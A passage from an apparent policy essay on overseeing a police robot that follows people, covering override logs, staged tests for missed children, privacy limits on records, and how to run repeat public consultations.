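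Each line of the override log should give the rule's number and its cell, such as "people who are stopped, autonomy". A reviewer who sees 20 overrides of the rule against following people could then look up the position behind it. If operators followed 18 of those people because they had seen a gun that the caller never mentioned, the rule may need another exception. If it was because the people looked nervous, the operators are ignoring the position of the people in that row, and changing the rule to match the operators' habits would make things worse.

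Some failures don't show up in ordinary logs. For example, a child whom the software misses looks the same in the log as an adult. Of the about 907 people with no flag in the 1,000 encounters, five are children, so an auditor who watched 100 of those recordings at random would more often than not find no missed child. Watching them would also mean viewing the footage that residents did not want. Regular staged tests, with children whose parents have agreed, would measure the miss rate better.

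The logs need limits too, because a record of everyone the robot followed also shows where those people went. An independent office could keep the details for a short time and publish only totals, perhaps in the annual report that California's Assembly Bill 481 already requires.

A repeat consultation should ask some of the original participants the same questions in the same words, so that the organisers can tell a change of opinion from a change of participants. It should also recruit people who have met the robot since, because the original group leaves out those with the most experience of it. The kidney studies found that some people change their answers to hard cases within two weeks for no clear reason, so a few changed answers do not show that experience has changed anyone's mind. The organisers should ask participants for their reasons and record whether the robot has followed, helped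 or filmed each of them.

People who had the worst encounters with the police may have stopped calling them and may ignore the invitation to take part. Support for the robot could then rise because its critics have left the consultation. The organisers should record how many people in each row of the matrix declined or could not be found, and go back to the law centres and community groups that first put them in touch with participants.

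When a position changes, the organisers should first revise the cell, noting the date and the reasons, and only then ask the engineers to change the rule. They should keep the old entry in the record. If residents later ask why the robot now follows people for 50 metres, they can see whether someone in the affected row agreed to it.
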